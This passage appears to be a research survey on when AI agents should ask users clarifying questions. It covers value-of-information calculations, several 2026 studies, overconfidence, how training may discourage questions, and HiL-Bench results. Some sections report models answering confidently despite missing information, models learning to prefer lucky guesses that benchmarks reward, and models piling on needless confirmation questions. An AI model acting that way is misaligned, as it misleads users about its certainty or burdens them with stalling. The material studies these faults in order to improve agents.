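The idea comes from decision theory. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out how to calculate the expected gain from collecting more data before making a decision. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to ship a batch of parts can test a few first, and can use the method to estimate the value of the test before seeing the results. Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), and the expected gain is now known as the value of information.

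The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state a basic theorem that waiting for information is strictly better if the information is free and might change the decision. The decision-maker can always ignore the information and do no worse, and sometimes it will point to a better choice. Answers from users aren't free, because asking interrupts them, so an agent has to weigh the value of an answer against the interruption.

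Horvitz applied this reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

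The best choice depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose the outcomes have these values, on a scale from zero to one:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, acting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p on average, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.7p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 37.5%, asking is best between 37.5% and about 71%, and acting is best above that. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on other work. If its value fell from 0.2 to zero, LookOut's threshold for acting would rise to 78%.

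LookOut's users could change the values or set the two thresholds directly. In this scheme, a person has to decide how useful it is to be asked. The value-of-information rule instead calculates this usefulness from what the agent would do with each possible answer.

### Deriving the rule

Dong and colleagues set out the calculation in these steps:

1. The agent has a belief b about what the user wants, which gives a probability b(θ) to each possible intention θ.
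2. Let U(θ, a) be how good the result is if the user wants θ and the agent takes action a. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available action: V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summing over θ.
3. Each possible answer y to a question q would give the agent a new belief, b_y, and it would then take the best action under that belief. The average over the answers, weighted by how likely each one is, is the value of acting after asking: V_post(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y).
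4. The value of information is the difference: VoI(q) = V_post(q) − V(b).
5. The agent subtracts c, the cost of asking. If at least one question still has a positive value, it asks the best one and starts again with its new belief. If none does, it acts.

In the "cancel my job" incident, suppose the agent is 95% sure which job the user means. Cancelling the right job is worth 10, cancelling the wrong one loses 50, and interrupting the user with a question loses 1. Acting now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. If the user names the job first, the agent is certain to cancel the right one, which is worth 10. The answer therefore adds 3, which is more than the 1 lost by interrupting, so the agent should ask.

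Now suppose the user could restart a wrongly cancelled job with a single command, so the mistake subtracts only 1. Acting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45. The answer would add only 0.55, which is less than asking would subtract, so the agent should act without asking.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. The reply to "Why are you cancelling it?" might reveal a lot about the user, but the agent would cancel the same job regardless. Such a question can still score highly on a measure based purely on information gain, which is how much an answer reduces uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* builds on that kind of measure but also aims to improve tool use afterwards. Ask2Decide, a test described in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), uses decision problems for which a solver can compute exactly how much each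 missing fact matters. An answer may also lose value as work proceeds, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) investigates.

### Why a fixed confidence threshold fails

A simpler policy is to ask whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed threshold. The agent is 95% sure in both versions of the example, so under this policy it does the same thing in both. If the threshold is 90%, it acts both times and risks a serious mistake, and if the threshold is 99%, it asks both times and bothers the user about something trivial.

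How confident an agent should be before acting without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the agent's confidence is p, a correct cancellation has a value of 10, and a wrong one does harm of L. As long as acting on the best guess is better than doing nothing, the user's answer is worth (1 − p)(10 + L). If the interruption does harm of 1, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 98.3% for a mistake with harm of 50, but only below 90.9% for a mistake with harm of 1.

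*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) still uses a fixed threshold when building its training data. It has several language models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning, and marks the request as needing clarification if the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, is at least 0.45. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks something essential, and a further one settles disagreements. But the entropy cut-off is the same whether the request is for gift ideas or about a drug dose.

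### Estimating the value with a language model

To apply the rule, an agent needs a value for every term. Dong and colleagues get most of these values by prompting a language model during the task, without training it. The model first estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. In a flight-booking task, for example, it estimates how likely the user is to prefer a lower value of some feature, a higher value, or neither. It then considers a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, because an open question would have too many possible replies to evaluate.

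For each goal the user might have, the model predicts how the user would answer a given question. It then weights these predictions by the current probability of each goal to get the overall probability of each answer. To estimate how an answer would change the probabilities of the goals, the model adds the imagined question and answer to the conversation and estimates those probabilities again. The researchers set the penalty for asking a question and the rewards for success.

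They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models now, on four tasks:

- identifying one of 100 animals through yes-or-no questions, with a reward of 1;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, with a reward of 10;
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices;
- buying a product online after the researchers had removed details from the request.

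They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it thought it should, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 did as well on the flight task when it asked 1.5 questions on average as when it always asked four. It diagnosed 78% of patients correctly with about eight questions, the same as when it always asked ten. When it used a 90% confidence threshold instead, it stopped sooner and diagnosed only 65% correctly.

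Two comparisons show the effect of stakes. With the threshold, the model stopped questioning a patient after nine questions, 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. With the value-of-information rule, it asked several more questions and changed the diagnosis to constipation. In the lower-stakes animal game, the model using the rule stopped after eight questions, when it was 55% confident and had the right animal. With the threshold, it continued until the seventeenth question.

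Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined score on the animal and medical tasks as the penalty for asking a question rises.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
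| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the best alternative at each cost after seeing the scores. A developer wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use, and the best choice kept changing. But at a cost of 0.20, the agent did worse than if it had never asked anything. An agent with accurate estimates would ask only when it stood to gain, so this shouldn't happen on average. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. GPT-4.1 also fell slightly behind in two conditions, scoring 14.14 against 14.40 for a fixed twenty questions in the guessing tasks, and 0.52 against 0.54 for never asking in the shopping task.

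### Open-ended requests and later corrections

An agent often has no ready-made list of what the user might want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, a method for such cases. In its question-answering version, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The agent uses these scores as its belief about what the user means. The model then drafts an answer and scores it against each guess. It also proposes five questions, simulates one reply to each question under each guess, and estimates how much each reply would improve its answer.

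REVOIR also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a mistake afterwards, which makes acting another way to learn what the user wants. It increases the value of acting by the expected improvement from a correction, minus the effort of writing one. It estimates the chance of a correction from the agent's uncertainty, so an agent that is 95% sure expects a correction 5% of the time.

The researchers first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. With GPT-5.4-mini, a version that maximised information gain was about as accurate but asked more questions. With a small Llama model and a user who could correct wrong answers, REVOIR scored 0.57 out of 1 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the information-gain version scored 0.58 with 6.9. Only REVOIR needed less total input from the user once corrections became possible.

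The possible gains on this test were small. A model that answered without asking scored about 0.50 to 0.56, and one that had seen the reference answer scored about 0.62. The simulated user could also check each answer against its intended meaning, but real people overlook mistakes, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. An agent that relies on users to correct it will therefore act too often.

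The second test involved cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For users it had no examples of, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so the test mainly shows that REVOIR found useful questions and used the answers well. It provides little evidence about whether the method can tell when a useful answer isn't worth the interruption.

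Increasing general reasoning effort didn't produce the same behaviour. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions above low reasoning effort. The researchers suggest it spent the extra reasoning on improving its answer, without considering whether it needed to ask.

### Using the trade-off as a score

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the trade-off between results and questions to score whole conversations, and then to train a model. The agent itself doesn't calculate the value of a question. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting step by step when some relevant facts are hidden. Here the hidden fact is the task the user has in mind.

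A simulated user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the real task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The agent can talk with the user for up to 15 turns. After each turn, the researchers ask it in a separate conversation to rank 15 candidate tasks. Its score is 1.5r − 0.02T, where T is the number of turns and r runs from 1 if the right task is at the top of the final ranking to 0 if it is at the bottom. Moving the right task up one place adds about 0.107 to the score, slightly more than the 0.10 deducted for five turns. The deduction per turn is the same whether a mistake would be trivial or disastrous.

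When users started out vague, fourteen models ranked the right task first in 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of coding tasks. GPT-5.4 typically committed within about two turns. In an easier version with five shopping items and fuller opening descriptions from users, 50 people playing the assistant got 48% right, and the best model got 37%. When the models chose an item after reading the transcripts of those people's conversations, the median model's score rose from 25% to 49.5%. The models could interpret good answers, but they hadn't asked the questions that produced them. A rule that chooses among poor questions can't make them better, although it can limit how many the agent asks.

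### When the agent is too sure of itself

The calculation is reliable only if the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose cancelling the right job is worth 10, cancelling the wrong one is worth −50, and interrupting the user is worth −1. An agent that is 99% sure which job to cancel will estimate that an answer would add 0.6. That is less than the 1 it would lose by interrupting, so it will act without asking. If it is right only 95% of the time in cases like this, an answer would actually add 3, and the agent loses 2 on average by not asking.

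Agents do tend to err in this direction. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting an agent to report its confidence, and in all three the reported confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that preference training can make models more overconfident, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that using tools can too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an overconfident mistake by one part of a system can pass into the steps that follow.

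Larger models can make confident mistakes more often. Among the Qwen3.5 models that Dai and colleagues tested on professional tasks, the share of conversations that ended in a confident but wrong choice rose from 7.4% for the smallest to 16.8% for the largest, although the largest was also right more often.

Defenders of the approach reply that developers can correct the probabilities. An agent's confidence can still show which answers are more likely to be right, and a developer who knows that "99%" means 95% can adjust for it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) concludes that giving models well-calibrated probabilities is the key to good decisions when getting information takes time or other resources. Training can also help. After Dai and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3.5 model with reinforcement learning on their shopping score, confident mistakes fell from 53% of conversations to 19%.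 The model chose the right product only somewhat more often, 24% of the time instead of 15%, so most of the improvement came from being less sure when it was wrong.

Calibration alone isn't enough, however. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it can't use that confidence to choose which requests to ask about.

Users can also name the wrong job. If they do so 4% of the time and the agent simply obeys, acting on the answer is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 50 = 7.6. That is only 0.6 more than acting on the agent's own guess, which is too little to justify the interruption. A better agent would combine the reply with what it already knew, and check again if the user named a surprising job.

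### Values that nobody has stated

Users don't give an agent a numerical value for each outcome, such as 10 points for cancelling the right job and minus 50 points for cancelling the wrong one. In the experiments, the researchers chose the rewards or had a language model score the results. Neither approach shows whether an agent can judge for itself how much a mistake would harm a particular person.

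One reply is that rough values are often enough. In the worked example, the agent should ask if the harm from a wrong cancellation is greater than the benefit of success, which is 10. It doesn't need to know whether the harm is 50 or 500.

Horvitz also replies that anyone who sets a threshold directly is already assuming some set of values. Suppose success is worth 10 points and asking a question takes away 1. A developer who tells the agent to ask below 90% confidence is then treating a wrong cancellation as worth 0, as if it did no harm. A threshold of 99% implies a value of −90. This is a good argument against thresholds, because they still depend on assumed values but make them harder to see. It doesn't tell the developer what the right values are.

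Permission is harder to include in this calculation. An agent that is certain the user would say yes gains no information by asking, so under the basic rule it should act. A user who wants to approve every purchase because the money is theirs won't accept that. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds what the user has authorised to the calculation, so an answer can be valuable because it gives the agent permission, even if the agent learns nothing else from it. But someone still has to decide whether permission is a benefit to weigh against the interruption or a condition the agent must meet however disruptive asking is.

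### Looking one question ahead

The methods from Dong and colleagues and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* value a question as if the agent would act immediately after the answer. This can make a useful series of questions look worthless. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a job, four jobs are equally likely to be the one they mean, and the agent can ask only yes-or-no questions. Cancelling the wrong job would leave the user 50 worse off. One answer narrows the choice to two jobs, but cancelling either would still be too risky, so the agent would do nothing, as it would have without asking. The first question therefore appears to have no value, even though two questions would identify the job and leave the user 8 better off after subtracting the burden of both.

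In this case the agent could list all four jobs in one question. The general solution is to plan several questions ahead, but the number of possible conversations grows very quickly. REVOIR accepts the limitation to keep the calculation practical to run, and leaves better planning to future work.

The animal game suggests that this weakness may have helped hide the method's failure to look more than one question ahead. If 100 animals are equally likely, a guess has a 1% chance of being right, and a guess after one yes-or-no answer has a 2% chance. With a reward of 1, the first answer is worth 0.01. An agent that calculated this correctly but looked no further ahead would refuse to ask at a cost of 0.05, and would lose almost every game. At that cost, GPT-4.1 asked more than eleven questions on average and identified 74% of the animals, presumably because it overestimated each question's value,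 which happened to make up for not looking further ahead. Such overestimates would also explain why Gemini kept asking when questions cost 0.20. More accurate probabilities might therefore make this version of the method worse unless it also planned further ahead.

### Who sets the cost of asking

None of the three methods measures the burden a question places on a real person. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that modelling the mental effort involved is an unsolved problem. Dai and colleagues apply a penalty of 0.02 per turn. REVOIR's question-answering version lets users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message, a limit they can at least understand. But messages within that limit carry no penalty, so an agent can ask ten short questions, interrupting the user each time, without being penalised.

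Supporters can point out that the rule works with any measure of cost, including one that changes with the user's situation. Horvitz had already begun collecting suitable data in 1999. He recorded how long people spent reading an email before they turned to the calendar, found that they took longer with longer messages, and had LookOut wait accordingly before offering help. *Calibrate-Then-Act* cites work by Berant and colleagues, who trained models to adjust how they clarify to the cost they are given.

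A realistic cost can still lead to uncomfortable decisions. In the version of the example where a mistake costs 50, the agent asks if a question costs less than 3. If the user has gone to bed and an idle night would cost 4, an agent following the rule cancels the job at once, with a one-in-twenty chance of destroying the wrong one. Horvitz's advice for such cases was to do less but do it correctly. If the agent can suspend the job until morning, the calculation should include that option, which may be better than asking or cancelling.

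## The case that training has taught models not to ask

Models can often use the answers to questions that they would not have asked. In the shopping test by Dai and colleagues, the median model's score roughly doubled when it read conversations in which people had asked the questions. Supporters of the fourth view think models don't ask these questions because common training methods penalise asking, which teaches models to guess.

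### Why raters might prefer a guess

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, set out how preference training could have this effect:

1. Raters read a conversation and rank several candidates for the model's next message.
2. One candidate may be a full answer based on a guess about what the user meant, and another may be a clarifying question. The answer looks complete, while the question hasn't yet given the user anything.
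3. The question pays off one turn later, when the user has replied and the model can use the reply. The raters never see that turn.
4. Raters therefore tend to choose the answer, and the model learns to ask less often.

Developers often keep only the choice most raters made, which can make this worse. Suppose five people rate replies to a question about "football", and three of them have American football in mind. Those three may prefer a reply that assumes American football over one that asks which sport the user meant. The training data then marks the guess as the better reply, even though it would mislead two users in five and the question would have served everyone.

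Raters often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found clear disagreements on 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in another. An underspecified prompt was one reason for about a fifth of the disagreements they analysed. They also found that reward models, which developers train to predict raters' choices, favoured one response about as decisively when the raters had split as when they had agreed.

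Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument in *COLLABLLM* to any reward that scores one message at a time, and test it on document editing. They trained copies of a small Llama model with a reward for good results, efficiency and interactivity. Some copies were rewarded for their immediate response, and others for how the conversation went over the next one to three simulated turns. The copies trained to look ahead produced better documents and more interactive conversations. This is good evidence that scoring single messages makes models less collaborative, but the interactivity scores are an AI judge's ratings, which don't measure how often the models asked clarifying questions.

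### Rewarding lucky guesses

Task benchmarks may also discourage questions. If a test checks only the final answer, a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model has checked with the user. If a request has two equally likely meanings and nobody is available to reply, a model that guesses scores 0.5 on average, while one that asks scores zero. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming often scores answers this way, because every problem is assumed to have a valid solution.

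Models learn not to ask because their training tasks leave out the user. If a simulated user could reply, a model could ask a question and still score 1.

### Early evidence from Shaikh and colleagues

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared people with models that are now old. They took 300 conversations in which one person taught, persuaded or emotionally supported another. At each of the teacher's, persuader's or supporter's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write its own message from the same history. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see", which help people establish that they understand each other. GPT-3.5 used them 77.5% less often than people did.

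Clarifying questions made up a small part of that gap, because people rarely asked them either. They appeared in 3.8% of the teachers' messages and 0.6% of GPT-3.5's. In the emotional support conversations, the rates were 3.1% for people and zero for GPT-3.5. A later analysis of real chat logs by Shaikh et al. (2025) found that language models were three times less likely than people to initiate clarification.

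To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages and tested ten saved versions from each. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example conversations. It had no detectable effect on how closely the model's questions and acknowledgements matched those of people at the same points in a conversation. The match got steadily worse during the second stage, direct preference optimisation, which is a common form of preference training.

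This result measures whether the model asked at the same points as a person, not how often it asked, though people often cite it as proof that preference training stops models from asking. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16% after preference training, while clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference too small to mean much. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, the three behaviours became 7% to 12% less frequent on average, depending on the training method. If the effect on GPT-3.5 was similar in size, preference training explains only a small part of the 77.5% gap.

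Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. Its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, and it still asked its few clarifying questions at different points than people had.

### What is known about raters

Shaikh and colleagues also counted questions in UltraFeedback, the preference data they had used for Mistral. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred responses and 18.4% of rejected ones. Responses with a question were therefore preferred about 43% of the time, a modest disadvantage. The count includes every kind of question, and the preferences came from an AI model, so it doesn't establish how people rate clarifying questions.

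Zhang, Knox and Choi present their account of raters as speculation, and they didn't ask people to choose between questions and answers. They did use a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences to choose among clarifying questions when training three small models. On a 100-point scale, final answers improved by 2.4 points for one model and 0.7 for another, and got 0.6 points worse for the third. When the researchers instead chose questions by whether the questions led to the right answer, all three models improved by at least five points. Single-turn preferences are evidently a poor guide to which question to ask. But the reward model only compared questions with other questions, so the test provides little evidence about whether raters prefer an answer to a question.

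The evidence about AI raters is more direct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that AI judges in a popular benchmark unduly penalised models for asking users to clarify underspecified prompts. If developers use similar judges as raters in training, preference training could teach models not to ask even if people don't mind questions.

### Failing to notice, or carrying on anyway

A model might fail to ask because it doesn't detect that anything is missing. In that case, rewarding questions more wouldn't be enough, because the model still wouldn't detect when one is needed.

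Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this on ten older models with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models to answer the same questions, the Claude models sought clarification most often, but only about 5% of the time.

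This is weaker evidence than it looks that models notice ambiguity and ignore it. Many of the models also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity was a tendency to call everything ambiguous. Also, a prompt that asks for an answer discourages the model from asking a question.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by examining models' written reasoning. The study gave two reasoning models questions that lacked essential information, then checked whether each model mentioned the gap in its reasoning and whether it then declined to give a definite answer. Declining is different from asking, but both require the model to act on the gap. The table breaks down the results.

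| Model | Didn't mention the gap | Mentioned it but answered anyway | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |

Both explanations are therefore partly right, but failing to notice was the more common problem. These failures may be somewhat overcounted, since a model can notice a problem without writing it down. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem can be solved, but fail to decline when it can't.

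When the two models were instructed to check for missing information before solving the problem, the share of questions they declined to answer rose to 52.7% and 65.8%, about as much as with reinforcement learning that rewarded declining. Both also mentioned the missing information more often. The models therefore already had much of the ability but didn't use it by default. This is consistent with a suppressed skill, although it doesn't show that training suppressed it.

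Perhaps the models had never learned to act on missing information. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), models failed completely on ambiguous queries until supervised fine-tuning taught them what to do. This is a reason to train models to ask, but such training should not be described as restoring a lost ability.

### Measurements before and after each stage

The most useful comparison comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models ask for clarification, express uncertainty or say they don't know when they shouldn't give a definite answer. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but omits her weight.

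The researchers tested Tülu 3, a series of models with a version released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both tended to make the models better at holding back on most types of question. But the models got worse on questions whose context left out a necessary detail, like the dog's weight, and the sharp drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example conversations may have contained too few incomplete requests. A model that sees only complete requests with complete answers would learn to always answer.

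The next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made the models worse at holding back from answering. Two other models with extra training in reasoning were also worse at this, by 24% on average, than the versions without it, even on mathematics and science. This supports the argument about lucky guesses, which the researchers offer only as a hypothesis.

These results count against preference training as the main cause. They don't rule it out, because the test gives the same credit for "I don't know" as for a useful question, and preference training could encourage caveats while discouraging questions.

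### Models that ask too much

Some developers' models ask often, which suggests that preference training doesn't always suppress questions. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run and Gemini 3 Flash in half of them, and OpenAI has had to treat unnecessary confirmation requests as a fault. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also found large differences between models. Llama 4 Scout usually reached the right answer but took too many turns, and changing only the prompt could alter how a model balanced speed against finding out what the user meant.

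Supporters can reply that single-turn preferences discourage models from asking, while other parts of training encourage it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both. Its developers trained a model on tasks with a simulated user who didn't always give all the necessary information at the start, and some of these tasks required the model to ask. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The training also included penalties for needless follow-up questions and for "clarifying instead of answering".

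In this case the developers discouraged questions because the model had been asking too many, so a model's reluctance to ask may be partly due to overcorrection. The case also makes the reply plausible, but a theory that says training can push models either toward or away from asking is hard to test by counting how often finished models ask.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test the competing explanations on Olmo 3, an open family of models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 versions of Olmo 3 for a different purpose. These include the original model, versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and six that went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning. Researchers could give every version a user who can reply and the same tasks, once complete and once with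 a detail removed.

To test this, researchers would need to measure whether a model detects a missing detail separately from whether it asks about it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows one way to do this, in a study of whether models can tell human writing from AI writing. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers didn't, and on average those answers got worse after training. Researchers could use the same method to look for cases where a model detects a missing detail but doesn't ask about it.

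Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

- If single-turn preferences are to blame, asking should fall during preference training while the classifiers still detect the missing detail.
- If the example conversations are to blame, asking should fall earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.
- If rewards for lucky guesses are to blame, asking should also fall in the six versions that never had preference training.
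- If models simply don't notice, the classifiers should find little at any stage.

The original model would be hard to compare with the rest because it has only learned to continue text and may not behave like an assistant. A second experiment would avoid this problem by starting several copies from the same fine-tuned version and giving them preference training on the same prompts and responses. For one copy, raters would judge each response alone. For another, they would first see the user's reply and what the model did with it. If the first copy asked fewer useful questions than the second, the way raters judge responses would be the cause. Running both experiments on tasks with no missing information would also show whether the second copy had learned when to ask or just to ask more.

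## Testing whether agents ask the right questions

A test has to establish which of an agent's questions were worth asking, because counting them doesn't show whether it asks well. After Beam's developers trained a model to ask questions, it began asking when no information was missing. Researchers look at whether a question is necessary, meaning the agent fails the task without the answer, and whether it is useful, meaning the answer changes the result.

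Suppose a user asks for a list of "overcrowded" schools and has a particular number of pupils per classroom in mind. If that number isn't in the files, the agent needs to ask for it, because otherwise it will almost certainly list the wrong schools. If the user also forgot to say how to sort the list, asking about that is useful but not necessary, since the agent can finish without the answer but might make a better list with it. If every school in the database is far above any plausible limit, asking for the exact number is neither necessary nor useful, even if the question sounds important.

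Researchers can test whether a question is necessary by running agents with and without the missing detail. They can also check whether it is useful by working out the best decision under each possible answer, but only for problems a computer can solve.

### Gaps that agents can't guess

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built the most thorough test of necessity, HiL-Bench, and describe it in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026). Half of its 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems, and half from BIRD, where the agent answers a question by writing an SQL database query. Human experts planted 1,131 gaps in these tasks, three to five in each. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries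 in the Middle East". The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

Each gap had to meet seven conditions:

- it could plausibly arise in real work;
- a solution that ignored it would be wrong or unusable;
- it has one exact answer;
- there are too many possible answers to guess or search through, which rules out common defaults such as three retries;
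- answering it doesn't reveal the answer to another gap;
- the answer appears nowhere the agent can look;
- it fits the task, and isn't a requirement that no engineer would have thought of.

Human reviewers checked each task in five or six rounds. Each task also had to pass two automatic checks. Reference models could solve it no more than 5% of the time when they had no way to ask questions, and at least one model had to solve it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. The checks show that models fail because they lack that information, not because the task is too hard. But they test all the gaps in a task at once, so the claim that any single gap is enough to make a model fail rests on the reviewers' judgment.

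Most gaps appear only as the agent works, which the researchers confirmed by running a model without access to the database. When the agent finds a gap, it can ask a simulated user about it. The simulated user is an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the gaps and their answers. If the question targets a gap, the simulated user gives the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It also rejects questions that are too broad, and if a question covers two gaps, it answers only one.

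### How Ask-F1 works

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions on two measures. Precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps it asked about. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions that together cover four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. If the agent had covered the same four gaps with five questions, it would have scored 80%.

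Ask-F1 can still rank an agent that can't finish the task above one that can. An agent that asks one good question about the five gaps and guesses the rest has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and a score of 33%. An agent that covers all five gaps with 50 questions scores only 18%. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report how many tasks each model solved. Ask-F1 also treats every gap as equally important and every wasted question as equally annoying, which conflicts with the value-of-information view.

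### Results from April 2026

With complete information, four leading models of the time solved 75–89% of the tasks at least once in three tries. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4–24%. The table gives the results for each kind of task, in per cent.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when deciding whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
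| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
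| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The fall in solved tasks makes the models look worse at asking than they were, because a model can ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. A typical task has four gaps, and an agent that misses one is supposed to fail. If Claude had a 61% chance of asking about each gap in a database task, independently of the others, it would cover all four in 14% of runs. With three tries per task, it would do so at least once for about 36% of tasks, close to the 39% it solved.

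By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 should have solved less than 1% of the database tasks, but it solved 17%. Either it concentrated its questions on a minority of tasks, or some of the gaps were easier to work around than the reviewers thought.

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and they found a different pattern in each family of models:

- **GPT models** rarely noticed a gap and worked confidently from a wrong belief. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task on average, where there were usually four gaps to fill.
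- **Claude Opus 4.6** explored at length and sometimes recognised that it was stuck, but often submitted an answer anyway.
- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** asked the most on database tasks, 6.6 questions each, but many were too broad to get an answer.

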